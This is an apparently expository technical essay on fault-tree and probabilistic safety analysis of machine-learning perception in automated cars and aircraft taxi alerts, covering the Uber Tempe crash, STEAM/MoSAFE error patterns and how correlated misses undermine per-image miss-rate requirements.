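No braking = (miss + lag + drop + misplace + mispredict + ignore) · (eb-miss + eb-off) + jam

This has twelve cut sets of two events each. Only *jam* remains a single event, because both systems need the brake controller.

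### Adding errors that involve no fault

The basic events in a conventional component fault tree represent things that break, but a detector can miss a pedestrian when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness, a limit in specification or performance, a functional insufficiency. It calls the circumstance that exposes the weakness, such as fog or glare, a triggering condition. The resulting errors fit the table above. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects, ghost objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as examples.

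Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 presentation from Siemens, puts such errors beside ordinary faults in a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree. A deficiency is an insufficiency together with its triggering condition, and it appears in the tree as one event. The trees also have a symbol for mitigation measures. *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), a US patent, gives this example of a component:

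Wrong output = (hardware failure OR deficiency of the learning algorithm) AND mitigation measure

The measure is a check on the algorithm while it runs. The AND gate makes sense only if the measure's event is the check failing to catch the error. Under the patent, an analyst can assign the check a diagnostic coverage, which is the share of errors it catches. Suppose the hardware fails in one encounter in a million, the algorithm errs in one in a thousand, and the check catches 90% of both. Wrong outputs then get through about once in 10,000 encounters, almost all of them because of the algorithm's deficiency. If the tree included only the hardware failure, the calculated rate would be one in ten million.

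Zeller tested the trees on a small rover that brakes for obstacles. The rover combines distance measurements from ultrasonic sensors with pedestrian detections from a camera and a YOLO network. In a purely qualitative analysis of two hazards, collision and unintended stop, Zeller worked back from the actuators to the sensors to find combinations of faults and deficiencies that still lacked a mitigation.

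One of Zeller's open points is that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available yet, though Bayesian networks might provide one. The patent, however, describes attaching probabilities to deficiencies and calculating with the usual algorithms. The two statements are compatible because a notation can include probabilities even if nobody yet knows how to obtain them.

Zeller also questions whether an insufficiency and its triggering condition always belong in one event. They often belong in separate events when two components share the condition. Suppose 5% of encounters take place at dusk, and each of two detectors misses 10% of pedestrians at dusk and none at other times. If the analyst combines dusk and the insufficiency in one event for each detector, each event has a probability of 0.005, and multiplying them gives 0.000025. If the analyst instead models dusk as a single event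 connected to both detectors, the probability that both miss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, 20 times as high, even if the detectors err independently at dusk.

The remaining open problem is that a vehicle in an open world faces different hazards in different situations, each with its own failures and deficiencies. The trees can include a top event for each hazard, but Zeller notes that this makes the model more complex.

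### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
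| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

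The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash and reported no sensor or system failure. In the braking table's terms, *mispredict* occurred but *miss* did not. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified the object, the software discarded the earlier positions. The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but the system treated her as stationary after most changes of class, and as travelling along the next lane whenever a class lasted a little longer.

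The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. It would then brake hard only if it could prevent the collision while keeping deceleration within 7 m/s² and the rate of change of deceleration within 5 m/s³. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

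A rough calculation shows that the car could just have stopped in time if its prediction had been correct 2.5 seconds before impact. It was then about 46 metres from the point of impact, and stopping from 45 mph within those two limits takes about 42 metres. By the time the system recognised the emergency, even immediate braking within the same limits would have led to an impact at more than 30 mph. The wrong predictions had therefore already made the crash unavoidable for the system as designed, and the one-second delay made it worse.

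An analyst with a component table would probably have found much of this chain in advance. To fill in the tracker's row, the analyst would have to ask what happens when an object's class is wrong, and Uber's engineers could have answered from their own code that the predicted path may be wrong too. The planner's row would have included the one-second wait, which blocks false objects but makes braking for real ones late. It would also have included the rule against braking hard when the system could no longer prevent a collision, which turns a "late" failure into an "omission".

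Volvo's emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. *Eb-off* was therefore certain, and setting it to 1 in the equation turns the twelve pairs back into six single events. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

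The operator was the only remaining safeguard. A table can include a human, with the rule that an operator who is looking away does not intervene. The Tempe event is then *mispredict* · *eb-off* · *looking away*. The probability of looking away is harder to determine. This operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time the car was moving. For comparison, the tank example assumed that the alarm or the response to it would fail 10% of the time. NTSB calls the prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so an operator may watch less closely the more reliable the system seems. That makes it wrong to multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

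The table would have been less useful for analyzing how the system treated people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) distinguishes specification insufficiencies, such as an incomplete specification, from performance insufficiencies, such as a radar's limited range. The omission of jaywalking is a specification insufficiency. An analyst who lists departures from the design intent won't find it, because the software was doing what its designers had intended. Zeller's trees can include such a deficiency, but only if someone has already thought of it.

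The NTSB's description suggests that the omission was only part of the problem. The software assigned no typical goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing path from their speed if it continually classified them as pedestrians, which it never did in this case. A component table can list "wrong class" as a possible failure, but it can't show why the software classified a person with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a bicycle. It would also miss the repeated changes unless the analyst had listed "changing class" as a separate failure, because the rules don't take earlier moments into account.

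NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber changed after the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, it no longer suppressed braking, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed enabled. All three changed rules or connections that a component table would contain. Uber replayed the crash's sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The replay does not show how much each repair contributed, because the new version contained other changes and the improvement included correct classification as well as better rules for handling errors.

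### Why a neural network resists a finite table

In the boiler study, Jahanian and colleagues used software to derive the rules for the control program from the program itself, which had more than 2,170 function blocks. If a block averages two readings, for example, its output can be too high only if at least one of the readings is too high. The derivation assumes that the program is correct, and therefore that a wrong output always comes from a wrong input.

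A neural network violates this assumption because it can miss a pedestrian even in a flawless camera image. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, point out that a network with no errors in its code or hardware can still give a wrong answer for an image unlike those it was trained on. They include "out-of-distribution sample" in a camera detector's list of failure modes. This keeps the list finite, but the analyst still doesn't know which images the entry covers.

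Nobody could list every possible image. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Grouping images by conditions such as light, rain, distance and clothing is more practical, but ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 groups. A group would also seldom have the kind of rule that HiP-HOPS needs. Among images of half-hidden pedestrians at dusk, for example, the network will find some people and miss others, so the analyst can enter a frequency but not a definite consequence. Named input failures, such as dirt on the lens, have the same problem. The dirt may make no difference, hide a pedestrian or create a false one, depending on which part of the scene it covers.

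When a component is too complicated to describe, fault-tree analysts normally divide it into simpler parts. Zeller says this is hard with machine learning because the network's structure is very complex, its behaviour is highly non-linear, and it does not separate into functional blocks that people understand. The specification is also incomplete, because developers specify the task through examples. Without a full definition of a correct output, an analyst can't list every way the output could be wrong.

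The analyst can still write a cautious rule that any image may lead to any failure at the detector's output. The cut sets derived from this rule remain valid and are enough to show that a car with one detector and no working emergency brake can fail to stop because of a single error, which is a good reason to change the design. However, they provide no probability and are the same for an excellent network and a poor one.

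Antonante and colleagues do without such rules by treating each module as a black box and checking its outputs while the car drives. One check might compare the obstacles found by the camera with those found by the lidar. In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and typically ran in less than five milliseconds. A comparison like this detects only disagreements, so it gives no warning if both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

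## Working back from a collision to a pattern of missed detections

When a detector misses an obstacle, the planning program receives no sign of the miss. *TRIM* (2026) calls this kind of failure silent. It is usually brief. If the sensor delivers ten frames a second, the detector gets another chance a tenth of a second later, and the car loses hardly any braking time.

A detector that misses a stopped car in 5% of frames will miss it, on average, in seven or eight frames of a 150-frame approach. If every miss led to "no braking", as *miss* does in the braking table, the vehicle would hit almost every stopped car it approached. The harm depends on how many frames the detector misses the car in, when those misses occur, how fast the vehicle is moving and how hard it can still brake.

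*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) builds fault trees whose events are patterns of errors over time. STEAM models how such errors cause harm, and MoSAFE is a procedure for finding the dangerous patterns in a particular vehicle.

### Patterns of errors and patterns of behaviour

STEAM refines the ISO 21448 chain from triggering condition to error to hazardous behaviour. Hits and misses over 150 frames can form 2¹⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁵, so an analyst has to group them. A hazardous error pattern is a group of sequences that can cause hazardous behaviour, for example all those with at least 19 misses. A hazardous behaviour pattern groups vehicle behaviours in the same way, for example all those in which the vehicle does not brake for at least 1.9 of 15 seconds.

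STEAM also sorts driving conditions by whether they affect the sensors' input, the consequences of a mistake, or both. Road friction affects only the consequences, the colour of an obstacle affects only the input, and the presence of the obstacle affects both. An analyst can therefore work out which lapses in braking cause a collision first, and consider colour and fog only when the analysis reaches the detector.

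### From the collision to the brakes

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary car. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind the other car, which takes 15 seconds and 112.5 metres. The planner keeps recalculating the braking it needs:

a = v² / (2(d − 5))

Here v is the car's speed and d its distance from the stationary car. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s².

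Czarnecki and Kuwajima use HAZOP guide words to find departures from this behaviour: no braking, less braking and more braking than intended. They analyse "no braking" in detail, assuming the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² while braking is interrupted until it is back at 15 m/s. Afterwards v is higher and d is smaller, so the formula gives a higher required deceleration. The car can make up for the interruption unless this exceeds 8 m/s².

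Timing makes a large difference. An interruption at the very start of braking could last 6.9 seconds without a collision, because the car would still have the 14 metres it needs for a full stop from 15 m/s. Later, much less is enough. Suppose the interruption starts at speed u and lasts τ seconds. The car is then u²/2 + 5 metres from the other car, covers uτ + τ²/2 metres while it accelerates, and needs another (u + τ)²/16 metres to stop. It just touches the other car if

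u²/2 + 5 = uτ + τ²/2 + (u + τ)²/16

The smallest τ that satisfies this is 1.97 seconds, the figure Czarnecki and Kuwajima give, and it occurs at u = 2.5 m/s. The most dangerous moment is therefore near the end, when the car, about 8 metres away, has almost stopped and pulls forward again.

Braking can also fail several times during one approach. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions totaling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds. The paper relies on a theorem, given without its proof, that one interruption can always replace several and do more harm. This makes it possible to classify every sequence of interruptions by its total duration. The table uses the car industry's severity classes, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (which includes fatal injuries).

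| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so 1.97 seconds is 19 steps, rounded down to be safe. If the car fails to brake in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, those failures cannot cause a collision.

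Weak braking is much less dangerous than no braking. If the brakes deliver 14% less than the planner's formula requires throughout the approach, the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps correcting. At half the required braking, the car overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is within its 5-metre margin.

The limit of 1.97 seconds applies only to this car and this approach. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a car that approaches at 40 km/h and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s², which leaves little in reserve, so an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a collision. A detector that is good enough for the first car could therefore be dangerous in this one.

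### From the brakes to the detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima work back from the brakes to the detector using the weakest precondition, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975 for reasoning about programs. It is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given result. For example, if a program adds 1 to x, the weakest precondition for ending with x > 10 is that x > 9 at the start. Programmers normally use it to show that a result will be correct, but here the result is a failure, so the precondition describes every input that would produce that failure.

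The analyst applies this to one component at a time:

| Component | Output pattern that can lead to a collision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | No braking in at least 19 of 150 steps | Calculation of speeds and distances |
| Tracker | No track in at least 19 of 150 steps | The planner fails to brake exactly when it has no track |
| Detector | Missed car in at least 19 of 150 frames | The tracker can hide misses but adds none |

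The planner's row is easy to trace back because each step without a track causes one step without braking. The tracker is harder because it drops a track only after the detector has missed the object in a set number of consecutive frames, so the effect of a miss depends on the frames around it. An exact description of the detector sequences that leave 19 steps without a track would be complicated, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima instead use the larger, simpler set of all sequences with at least 19 misses.

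This set includes many harmless sequences. Suppose a tracker has found the stopped car and drops a track only after nine misses in a row. The detector could then miss 134 of the 150 frames without any effect on braking in the model, as long as it found the car in every ninth frame. (A real tracker would have to guess the distance in between, and its guesses would get worse.)

The over-approximation is still safe, because a set of sequences can't be less probable than a smaller set inside it. If the detector produces 19 or more misses in at most one approach in a million, the dangerous sequences occur at most that often. However, developers may have to improve a detector whose misses would have done no harm. In the fault tree, Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw this step with a different arrow to show that it is a logical implication and that the larger pattern does not cause the smaller one.

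The argument fails if the tracker can add misses, as it can when it waits for several detections before starting a track. Suppose it starts a track only after three consecutive detections and drops it after nine consecutive misses. If the detector misses the car for nine frames and then finds it in two of every three, the tracker could go 20 frames without a track although the detector has missed the car in only 15 frames in all. Those 20 frames are two seconds without braking, which is enough for a collision if they come at the wrong moment.

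Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, observed a related delay in a simulator. When they removed the vehicle ahead from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as newly detected and started to brake 0.6 seconds late on average.

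The percentages should be treated with some caution because emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the undisturbed runs. It was supposed to start when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, but the time to collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds. The mechanism is still plausible, and an analyst can account for it by deriving the precondition from the tracker's rules for both starting and ending a track.

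### A check in the simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their model with WISE-ADS, a complete set of driving software, in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model's parameters to match the software and its car, a Lincoln MKZ. With these parameters, the approach took 56 frames, and the model predicted that the car would tolerate 7 frames without a track. Once the tracker has found the stopped car, it keeps the track through 9 missed frames, so up to 16 consecutive misses should be safe.

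They then injected 23 to 27 consecutive misses at the moment the model had identified as most dangerous, with 100 runs for each number of misses. No runs with 23 misses ended in a collision, but 17% of runs with 24 misses did, as did all runs with 27. Average accuracy would differ little between a detector that misses 23 of 56 frames and one that misses 27.

The model was too conservative mainly because it assumes full acceleration whenever braking stops, while the actual software accelerated more gently. For the safety argument, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adopt the simulator's limit and require that 24 or more misses in 56 frames be sufficiently rare. This gives up part of the guarantee, since the model supports a limit of only 16. Even after 100 runs without a collision, the true collision probability could still be about 3%. Another starting moment might also have been worse for the actual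 software than the one chosen using the model.

The model did save a lot of work. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more. They also modelled other behaviours, such as unintended acceleration and failure to yield at a stop sign, for a total of six scenarios, but checked only the braking interruption against the simulator.

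### Errors in detection and in speed

The planner's formula also uses the square of the car's own speed, so if the speed reading is 7% too low, the planner brakes about 14% too weakly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend the fault tree to cover too many missing tracks, too large an error in speed, and both together. They also point out that the limit on missing tracks must be recalculated for a car that already brakes slightly too weakly.

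The calculation of the probability of hazardous braking assumes that missed detections and speed errors are independent, but the only support given is a statement that this holds in the system analyzed. The assumption could fail in snow, which can cause both errors. Wheels that lock on a slippery road make a wheel sensor's speed reading too low, and falling snow can hide a car from the lidar.

Assuming that the two errors are independent does little harm in this tree. Either error alone is enough to cause the failure, so the analysis adds their probabilities, and that sum is never too low even if the errors are correlated. The assumption would matter more if the car had two detectors and failed to brake only when both missed the obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that simultaneous failures of redundant components need to be modelled explicitly.

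### Where the reasoning stops

Unlike the planner and the tracker, a neural network doesn't follow rules that engineers can read, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima trace a collision back only as far as the detector's output. They treat the sensor and the network together as a random source of errors and measure how often the hazardous pattern of missed detections occurs.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide driving conditions into classes, such as by type of vehicle ahead, its pose, road layout and weather, and test the detector on recordings from each class. Suppose the car approaches a stopped vehicle once per kilometre in clear weather and once per 100 kilometres in fog. Suppose also that the hazardous pattern of missed detections occurs in one in 10 million approaches in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog. Clear weather then contributes 10⁻⁷ hazardous patterns per kilometre and fog contributes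 10⁻⁶, so fog would account for most of the risk despite making up only about 1% of the approaches. They consider such rates sufficient even if nobody knows what caused a particular miss, whereas ISO 21448 calls for identifying the triggering conditions.

The test data should be continuous recordings, because separate images don't show how misses cluster. Salay and colleagues calculated the probability of a long series of misses from the miss rate for single frames, assuming that the frames were independent. They concede that this assumption is wrong for unusual cars, since a detector that has missed such a car once will probably keep missing it.

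*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses a program to find the classes. The program learns readable rules that link weather, street type, time of day and image contrast to the detector's errors, and it can also warn during driving when conditions look unreliable. For each class, it gives the share of images with an error, with a margin for sampling error. Because this share is based on single images, it is not the probability of a long series of misses. *TRIM* uses sequences, and investigates whether a lidar network's internal activations over several frames show that it is missing an object or is about to.

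Backward reasoning also requires a point between the network and the brakes where the signals, such as a list of objects and their distances, have a meaning that people can specify. In a system made mainly of neural networks, the parts exchange internal representations that people can't interpret. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that their derivation of error patterns does not apply to such systems, including recent designs that divide the network into modules.

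### Calculating forwards from an error rate

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, go in the opposite direction, from perception errors to collisions. Their basic formula is

collision rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation

A dangerous situation is one in which the error would lead to a collision. Oboril and colleagues estimated the probability of such a situation from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. They added up the time a car spends behind a braking vehicle or within five seconds of hitting a slower one.

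| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100 to 130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130 to 180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one serious miss in five would end in a serious collision. Human drivers on German motorways have a serious accident about once in 130,000 hours. To average 100,000 hours between serious collisions, a perception system could have only one serious miss every 20,000 hours.

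They also tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three serious misses, totaling 17 frames. Counting each frame as an error, they obtained about 12 errors per hour and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would have given a collision every 2.3 hours. They used an academic detector and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still, so neither figure is a forecast for a real vehicle. A tracker that bridges nine frames would also have covered at least two of the three misses, because at most one could have lasted nine frames or more.

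Oboril and colleagues recognise this problem but leave duration to later work. In their model, 1,000 frames have the same error rate whether they contain one miss of 500 frames or 100 misses of 5 frames. With such a tracker, the short misses would not affect the car, but the long one could last most of a minute. An analyst could combine the two methods by counting hazardous patterns, as MoSAFE defines them, instead of single frames.

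The formula also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful because a car that fails to detect a slower vehicle keeps driving towards it, so the error can create the dangerous situation.

### Injecting errors into a simulated car

An experimenter can also skip the derivation, inject errors into a simulated vehicle, and count the collisions. This can reveal effects that a model leaves out, such as the late braking in the study by Ganiuly and colleagues, but it covers only the errors and situations tested.

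*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. The car had to find a gap between five others that had the right of way. In about half of the runs, the researchers distorted the information passed from perception to control. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, more than phantom objects, delays or any other type of error tested.

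Duration mattered here too. Across all types of error, those that lasted for the whole run increased the odds 3.86 times, and intermittent ones increased them 2.34 times. An error probability of 50% increased the odds 8.53 times, but probabilities of 1% and 5% made no significant difference.

The probabilities mean different things for intermittent and lasting errors, so this result does not by itself confirm that occasional errors are harmless. An intermittent error with a 5% probability was present in one control cycle out of 20, with each cycle lasting about 15 milliseconds, while a lasting error with the same probability was present in one run out of 20 and absent from the others. On average, only about 18% of the runs counted as having a lasting error contained any error, so an error that does persist must be more dangerous than the factor of 3.86 suggests.

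Nascimento and colleagues also report that lasting errors reduced the average minimum distance to other cars by 1.73 metres, from 8.62. If the errors alone had caused this, the 18% of runs that contained one would have had to lose about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the original 8.62, so something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection. The collision figures seem less affected, since the odds of a collision did not rise when errors were rare.

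The effect also depended on which car the error involved. When the experimenters hid the first of the five cars or inserted a phantom in its place, the odds of a collision rose 6.09-fold. When they did the same with the third car, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the speeds and starting positions in their one scenario. The simple controller, which only aims for the nearest usable gap, probably also contributed.

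## Turning a fault-tree budget into a requirement on a neural network

Developers usually measure a detector by its average error rate over separate images. A fault tree instead requires the probability of a failure that matters to the vehicle, such as too many misses during one approach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) converts between the two for an aircraft. A neural network detects "no entry" signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted crew before they enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or turn onto a road. The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). That system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning.

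### Why fault trees leave software errors out

Aircraft engineers assign a failure probability to hardware but not to conventional software. A valve that worked yesterday may fail today because it has worn out, but an error in a program is there from the first day, and the same input always produces the same wrong result. Aviation guidelines therefore focus on finding and correcting errors, and they require more rigorous development when an error would have more severe consequences. Pai follows this practice and leaves out of the fault tree any errors in the program that decides whether to issue an alert and the program that passes it to the crew.

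The network appears in the tree as a basic event. Like a conventional program, it is deterministic, because it no longer learns once it is in use and the same image always produces the same output. But nobody knows which image will come next, so its errors have a frequency. Pai defines the failure probability the way Dong and colleagues defined the probability of misclassification, as the sum of the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network misses every sign that has the sun directly behind it and no others. If one image in 1,000 shows such a sign, the failure probability is 0.001.

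This reasoning works equally well for ordinary programs, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to them. In the nuclear industry, an international panel of experts agreed that reliability models can include software failure probabilities, according to the NRC's 2011 draft *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*. The difference between a network and a program is therefore mainly practical. Developers can correct an error they find in a program, but they generally accept a network knowing that it will miss some of the signs. Leaving the other two programs out of the tree makes it understate the probability of a missing alert if either contains an error.

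### From 2 in 10,000 to a miss rate

Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the alert as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Within that limit, they allowed the sign detector to miss a sign in 4 of 10,000 flights. They assumed that an average flight passes two no-entry signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 misses in 10,000. Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, which is consistent if the aircraft passes one sign before take-off and one after landing.

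The system has 12 images in which to find the sign. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s) travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time, then needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s². Detection begins no more than 85 metres from the sign, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find it. Twelve images in that time is a rate of about ten a second.

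If the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, the system confirms it and alerts the crew. It fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. (*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a similar counting rule on road video, where an error counts as persistent once it affects 10 of 15 frames, or half a second.) If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

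P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.000047, and all six terms add up to 0.00005. That is 5 failures in 100,000 taxi operations, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the budget of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves some margin.

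The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the counting rule. It would be about 0.17 with a threshold of 5 detections and about 0.08 with a threshold of 7. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, derived from a Poisson distribution. For those values, the binomial formula gives 4 failures in 10,000, twice the budget. A threshold of 3 or 4 would seem to permit an even higher miss rate, but only because Pai's calculation is limited to situations in which a sign is present. Pai leaves false alarms, which a low threshold makes more likely, for later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

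Developers can only estimate the miss rate from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many they need:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The inequality gives the number of independent images, n, needed for the measured miss rate to fall within ε of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 images. This number is conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need only about 6,800.

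### When the network keeps missing the same sign

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, taken through the same lens within 1.2 seconds. The network processes each image without using the earlier ones, but it will often make the same mistake on images this similar.

*Modelling correlation among successive imputs in software dependability analyses* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) describes this problem in conventional software that runs repeatedly, such as a program that controls an industrial process. The inputs that make such a program fail tend to lie next to each other, and successive inputs often follow a continuous path, so a program that has failed once is likely to fail on the next run too. Like Czarnecki and Kuwajima's car, the controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors but not a long one (Bondavalli, Chiaradonna et al., *A Contribution to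 Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*).

Road data also suggest that a detector's failures are correlated over time. The monitor in *TRIM*, which reads a detector's internal activations, was only modestly worse at predicting failures up to 1.5 seconds ahead than at recognising current ones. This would not be possible if each frame's failures were independent of what came before. The data do not record which object the detector missed, so the result may partly reflect scenes that are difficult throughout rather than a single object that the detector keeps missing.

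Suppose that 1% of no-entry signs are so faded that the network misses them in every image. Its average miss rate is still 0.1 if it misses the other signs in 9.1% of images, with independent errors. The probability of failure is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000027 = 0.01003

This is about 100 failures in 10,000 taxi operations, 50 times the budget and 200 times what the binomial formula gives for the same miss rate. Even if only one sign in 5,000 were so faded that the network missed it in every image, those signs alone would use up the budget but add only 0.0002 to the average miss rate. Pai's test would not detect them because its tolerance is 0.012, 60 times as large.

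No sign has to be hopeless for the budget to fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by Klotz with two parameters: how often failures occur on average, and how likely one failure is to follow another. They use it for successive tests of a protection system, but it can also describe successive images. With an average miss rate of 0.1, it gives the following results for the 12 images:

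| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Failures per 10,000 taxi operations | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 54 |

Even if a miss is only twice as likely after another miss as it is on average, the system exceeds its budget.

Rules that require consecutive misses are even more sensitive to correlation between frames. In an example that Salvi and colleagues use, a car's tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the miss rate is 0.1 and frames are independent, the probability of missing the vehicle in all of 14 given frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If the miss rate is the same but a miss follows a miss 90% of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or 2.5%.

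Salay and colleagues propose a more limited assumption. If rain or snow causes a detector's errors, they treat successive errors as independent only within that condition. For the aircraft, this would mean applying the binomial formula separately to each kind of weather. Suppose the network misses signs in 8% of images in dry weather and 28% in rain, and it rains during a tenth of approaches. The average miss rate is again 0.1, but the system fails 27 times in 10,000, almost always in the rain. A calculation based only on the average would not show this. Calculating by weather would still not account for the faded signs unless someone had made them a separate condition.

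### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial formula's assumption of independence, but uses the formula only to set the requirements. Developers may not use it to verify that a system meets them. They have to test the system on realistic, correlated images against all ten requirements on Pai's list, the first of which is the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

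That is a fair defence of the procedure, but it means the per-image requirement contributes little to meeting the budget. Pai argues that the requirements meet the budget "by construction" because they follow mathematically from it. For a miss rate of 0.1, this is true only if the misses are independent. The network that misses the same 1% of signs in every image satisfies the per-image requirement but fails 50 times as often as the per-operation requirement allows. Without any assumption about how misses cluster, an average miss rate of 0.1 guarantees only that the system fails in no more than 17% of operations (12 × 0.1 ÷ 7, if every failure involves exactly 7 misses and there are no other misses). Guaranteeing the budget without such an assumption would require a miss rate below about one in 8,600.

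Pai also calls the requirements the minimum, but the system can work with a miss rate above 0.1. Suppose a network misses each sign in the first five images, while the sign is still far away, and detects it in the remaining seven. Its miss rate is 5/12, or about 0.42, yet the system never fails.

Another requirement on the list probably doesn't close the gap. It limits the share of images in which the network misses a sign to 0.187 per approach, or at most two of the 12. If this applied to every approach, the system could never fail. But a network with independent misses and a miss rate of 0.1 would exceed the limit in 11% of approaches, so Pai presumably means an average, which the network that never sees the faded signs also meets.

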